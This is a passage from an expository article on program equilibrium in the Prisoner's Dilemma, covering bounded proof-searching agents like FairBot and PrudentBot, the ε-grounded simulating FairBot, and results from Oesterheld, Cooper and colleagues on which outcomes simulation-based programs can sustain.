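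Badly matched budgets can prevent cooperation. Suppose this PrudentBot meets another one with budgets of 10⁹ and 10²⁰. The smaller PrudentBot would need 10¹⁸ characters to prove that the other's cooperation test fails against DefectBot, but its second budget is only 10¹³, so it defects. The larger one finds no proof that the smaller one cooperates, so it defects too, and both earn 1, although each would cooperate with its own copy. Increasing the smaller one's second budget to somewhat more than 10¹⁸ restores cooperation. This corresponds to the earlier rule for unlimited searches, that each PrudentBot's DefectBot test must use a theory that proves the consistency of the theory in the other's cooperation test.

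These budgets limit the length of a proof, not the time spent finding it. A program that tried every string of up to a million characters would never finish in practice. A real agent would therefore need either a good method for finding proofs or someone to supply them, since checking a given proof is much faster.

### What the agents still rely on

FairBot_k defects against DefectBot only if PA has no contradiction within roughly k characters. Suppose another opponent halts and defects, and PA can verify this in t characters. If FairBot_k found a proof that this opponent cooperates, the two proofs together would give a contradiction of about k + t characters. So FairBot_k defects against this opponent if PA has no contradiction within about that length.

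Limited agents rely only on PA having no contradiction short enough for their searches to find, which is a weaker assumption than consistency. If the shortest contradiction in PA had 10^100 characters, FairBot_k with a budget of a million characters would still defect against DefectBot, whereas the unlimited FairBot would cooperate and earn 0. Limited agents also don't need PA to be sound, because all the programs halt and PA can prove what they do.

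A PA proof of ¬□ₖ⊥ still depends on the assumption that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove ¬□ₖ⊥ whether or not it was true. Pudlák makes the same point about ordinary consistency proofs, saying that a proof in a theory one does not already trust would be "useless". But the proof does let an agent that already relies on PA predict another agent's defection without moving to a stronger theory.

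### Proofs checked by machine and programs written by language models

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised limited agents in Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They believe this is the first such formalisation. They specify the proof system the agents use and assume that it is sound, a stronger assumption than two halting programs need. The outcomes they report are theorems about what the agents do, and where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, the theorem includes the answer as a condition. According to Levine, they also have an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

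Duclaux and colleagues also settled the match between limited versions of FairBot and CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022, using what they call a transposition argument. Judging from the definitions, it might work as follows. Swapping the letters C and D throughout FairBot_k's code turns it into CUPOD with the same budget, and vice versa. If the proof system treats the two letters alike, the same swap turns a proof that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot_k into an equally long proof that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate although PA proves that it defects, which is impossible if PA is sound. Both searches therefore fail, and FairBot_k exploits CUPOD, as it does when searches are unlimited.

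No one yet knows how large k must be for two FairBots to cooperate. Levine's open problem asks how much longer the proof of a sentence p can be than the proof of □p → p, the assumption of Löb's theorem. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would make it possible to calculate a sufficient budget. As a first step, Levine suggests running limited proof searches in a weak theory for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

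In other recent work, language models read and write the programs without searching for proofs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) restate the argument for two unlimited FairBots in an appendix, but their experiments do not use it. They give OpenAI's o4-mini model the source code of one player's strategy and ask it to write a program that responds well. The model then revises the program using error messages and the payoffs from trial games. The finished program does not read its opponent's code when it runs.

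Lin and colleagues did not test the Prisoner's Dilemma either. In their three matrix games, both players always receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. The programs reached the best joint outcome almost immediately in all three. In the fourth task, two agents had to collect food together in a grid world. Some runs came close to the best possible score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. These experiments show that a language model can use another program's code to coordinate with it, but do not test whether limited proof searches lead to cooperation.

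## Cooperation that does not rely on proofs

CliqueBot compares its opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only with exact copies, so its behaviour does not depend on any proof system. Programs that simulate each other also work without proofs, and can cooperate with many more partners. Levine counts these programs as a third family, after CliqueBot and FairBot.

### Simulation with a random exit

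A program that simply runs its opponent and copies the result never returns a move against its own copy, because each run starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by letting the program sometimes stop without running anything. The ε-grounded FairBot (here "grounded FairBot" for short) has a fixed small probability ε and works as follows:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
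2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own source code as input and returns whatever move the opponent returns.

Suppose two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1 meet. The first cooperates immediately with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs the second, which also cooperates immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the first again. The probability that the chain continues beyond n programs is 0.9ⁿ. This is about half a percent for n = 50 and approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

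Each program in the chain starts another with probability 1−ε. The expected number of simulations is therefore (1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + …, which equals (1−ε)/ε. For ε = 0.1 this is 9 simulations, or 10 programs including the original.

The last program in the chain cooperates. The program that ran it copies this move, and so does every program before it, back to the original. Each player starts a separate chain with its own random numbers, but both chains end in cooperation, so both players earn 2. The two programs can have different source code and values of ε. One of them can have ε = 0, since the other's exits are enough to end the chain.

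Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The end of the chain corresponds to the first round, and each step back corresponds to the next round.

### Why defecting does not pay

DefectBot returns D whenever the grounded FairBot runs it, so the grounded FairBot cooperates with it only with probability ε. DefectBot earns 3 in that case and 1 otherwise, which gives an average of

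3ε + 1(1−ε) = 1 + 2ε.

An opponent that always cooperates earns 2, and one that always defects earns 1 + 2ε, so defecting earns no more than cooperating if ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot earns 1.2.

The opponent also gains nothing by defecting only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability c, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)c, because it copies a separate run of the same program. The opponent's average payoff is then 1 + 2ε + (1−2ε)c. For ε below 1/2 this increases with c, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a Nash equilibrium if each has an ε of at most 1/2 and at least one ε is above 0. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because its version of the game has a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator.

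None of this assumes that PA is consistent. PA alone proves that the grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1−ε, but proving that the ordinary FairBot defects requires PA+1. The grounded FairBot defects because a program finished running and returned D, not because a proof search failed, and PA can check that run step by step. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability two sides of the same coin, since a completed simulation amounts to a proof of what the program does.

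Simulation can also work when proofs are infeasible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, which is easy to run but may be impossible to prove anything about.

### What simulation gives up

The grounded FairBot can be exploited, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. It earns 1−ε on average in that match, or 0.9 with ε = 0.1, while FairBot earns 1. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the average to 0.99, but it also raises the expected number of simulations from 9 to 99 when the grounded FairBot plays a copy of itself.

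In the recorded interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) finds these repeated calls a little wasteful, since the proof that two FairBots cooperate does not get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random, and work out the result without running each program in turn.

Long chains are a problem if the opponent has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can cooperate, but it may run out of time against a grounded FairBot. A commenter suggests giving each program a fixed number of computation steps, some of which it can pass to the programs it simulates.

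An opponent that never halts is a more serious problem, because the grounded FairBot doesn't halt either unless it happens to exit immediately. Oesterheld therefore assumes that programs halt, or that failing to halt counts as a fixed move such as D.

Like FairBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains why this may not be as bad as it looks. The opponent's programmer might have picked a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperates with the program before it. Suppose the programmer picks CooperateBot with probability 0.1 and the next program with probability 0.09. Defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 with probability 0.1, but it also makes the next program defect, which loses 2 with probability 0.09 if one cooperates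 with that program. The expected loss of 0.18 is larger than the expected gain of 0.1. But Oesterheld doubts that people choose programs this way in real tournaments, where a CooperateBot is more likely to be a badly written program and worth exploiting.

A simulating program could exploit CooperateBot by using PrudentBot's test. Before copying its opponent's move, it would run the opponent against DefectBot and defect if the opponent cooperates there. This test needs no stronger theory, but a calculation from the definitions shows that one run is too few for copies of the program to cooperate reliably. A copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it sometimes fails the test, and each failure makes the earlier programs in the chain defect too. With ε = 0.1, two copies would cooperate only about 53% of the time. If the program runs the test three times and defects only when the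 opponent cooperates with DefectBot in all three runs, this rises to about 99%, and the program still defects against CooperateBot 90% of the time.

However, *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that an opponent can detect such a test, because it is playing a naive program such as CooperateBot, and can behave differently than in the real game. The grounded FairBot avoids this problem by running the opponent on the same input as in the real game.

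The same post describes a program meant to avoid nested simulations altogether by editing the opponent's code. The program finds every call in which the opponent simulates it, replaces that call with C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer return D. It cooperates with a grounded FairBot, since both branches of the edited FairBot return C. But two of these programs defect against each other, because neither simulates the other and there is no call to replace.

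### Simulating programs against proof-searching ones

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the grounded FairBot and the ordinary FairBot cooperate with each other. So that PA can be used to prove statements about a program that uses chance, Oesterheld treats the program as reading an endless string of random bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, the grounded FairBot exits if its first three bits are 0. Let f be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded FairBot" and g be "the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random bits are".

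| Step | What PA proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □g → f | FairBot cooperates if its opponent provably does |
| 2 | f → g | The grounded FairBot either exits and cooperates or copies FairBot |
| 3 | □g → g | Steps 1 and 2 together |
| 4 | g | Löb's theorem, applied to step 3 |

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the grounded FairBot cooperates too. As with two FairBots, this does not depend on PA being consistent or sound. Oesterheld explains that playing against the grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

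An actual program cannot run an unlimited proof search, so the grounded FairBot would need the same oracle as FairBot to play this match. If FairBot_k replaces FairBot, both programs halt, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem they cooperate for large enough k. But the grounded FairBot must then repeat FairBot_k's whole proof search each time it simulates FairBot_k, which could take far too long in practice.

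Oesterheld also considers CIMCIC, an agent that Critch and colleagues introduced. It cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against the grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from that bot's definition, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem. If searches are unlimited, CIMCIC's rule, p ↔ □(p → q), is another way to define FairBot, because substituting □q for p gives □q ↔ □(□q → q), which PA proves.

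PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the grounded FairBot. The ordinary version requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1−ε. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the grounded FairBot cooperates only when it exits at random. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, the grounded FairBot passes this test, and both cooperate by the same argument as with FairBot. (The printed proposition puts the case θ = 1−ε on the wrong side, but the proof treats it correctly.) PA alone would be enough for the DefectBot test in this match, although PrudentBot still needs PA+1 to recognise FairBot.

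The next table gives the average payoffs for ε = 0.1 and the weakest theory in the tower that proves the outcome of each match, both calculated from the definitions.

| Opponent | Grounded FairBot earns | Opponent earns | Weakest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | PA |
| DefectBot | 0.9 | 1.2 | PA |
| CliqueBot | 0.9 | 1.2 | PA |
| A copy | 2 | 2 | PA |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | PA |
| PrudentBot | 0.9 | 1.2 | PA+2 |
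| PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 | 2 | 2 | PA |

The match with the ordinary PrudentBot takes PA+2 because PrudentBot defects only if its search in PA+1 fails.

Oesterheld concludes that any two of these agents (the grounded FairBot, FairBot, CIMCIC and the modified PrudentBot) form a Nash equilibrium. This claim is stronger than the claim that they cooperate, and it does depend on PA being consistent. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would still cooperate with the grounded FairBot, but the player using the grounded FairBot could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to DefectBot. Against the grounded FairBot, switching to DefectBot doesn't increase a player's payoff, whether or not PA is consistent.

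### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

The grounded FairBot does not extend easily to three players. Suppose each program exits with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run then starts 1.8 further runs on average, and the probability that all the runs finish is only 1/9.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making the simulated programs stop together. Each program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program therefore has a smaller count, so the nesting must end. The programs must also store and reuse the result of each run. Without this, repeated runs multiply so fast that the expected running time is infinite for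 small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

If all players receive the same list, these programs can sustain almost any outcome that conditional programs could sustain. More precisely, Cooper and colleagues prove that any average payoffs possible in the game are the result of some equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. Oesterheld tells Filan that he has very mixed feelings about such results because they allow many outcomes that are bad for someone.

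The result also requires the players to use the same list and the same ε. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but the theorem no longer establishes which outcomes they can sustain.

Without a shared list, each player simulates the others using its own random numbers, so it learns how they might act but not how they will act this time. This matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Cooperating gives the other player 2 and defecting gives oneself 1, whatever the other does, so each payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two moves. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result without a shared list, except that the players have to choose their moves independently.

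Other games are harder. In one of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double the amount. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. Player 2 can then gain by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average instead of $2. If player 1 runs the program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return $4, player 2 earns the most by always returning $4. This works because player 2's program can return the money without simulating anyone.

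Programs that learn about each other only by running each other cannot achieve some outcomes. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If pirate 1 defects, she gets 14 unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose she defects with probability 3/4. The others can each detect this in simulation at most 3/4 of the time, and they do so independently, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. Even then, she averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if they respond to a detected defection by defecting themselves. Both are more than the 10 she would get if everyone cooperated.

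Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium here without shared randomness, if the programs do not punish others by refusing to halt. Comparing source code makes this possible, because each pirate can submit a program that cooperates if all three programs are identical and hires a lawyer otherwise. Anyone who submits a different program then gets 9.

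Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness is still an open question. Oesterheld tells Filan that he is fairly sure proof-searching programs with shared randomness can sustain the full range, but that no paper has proved it.
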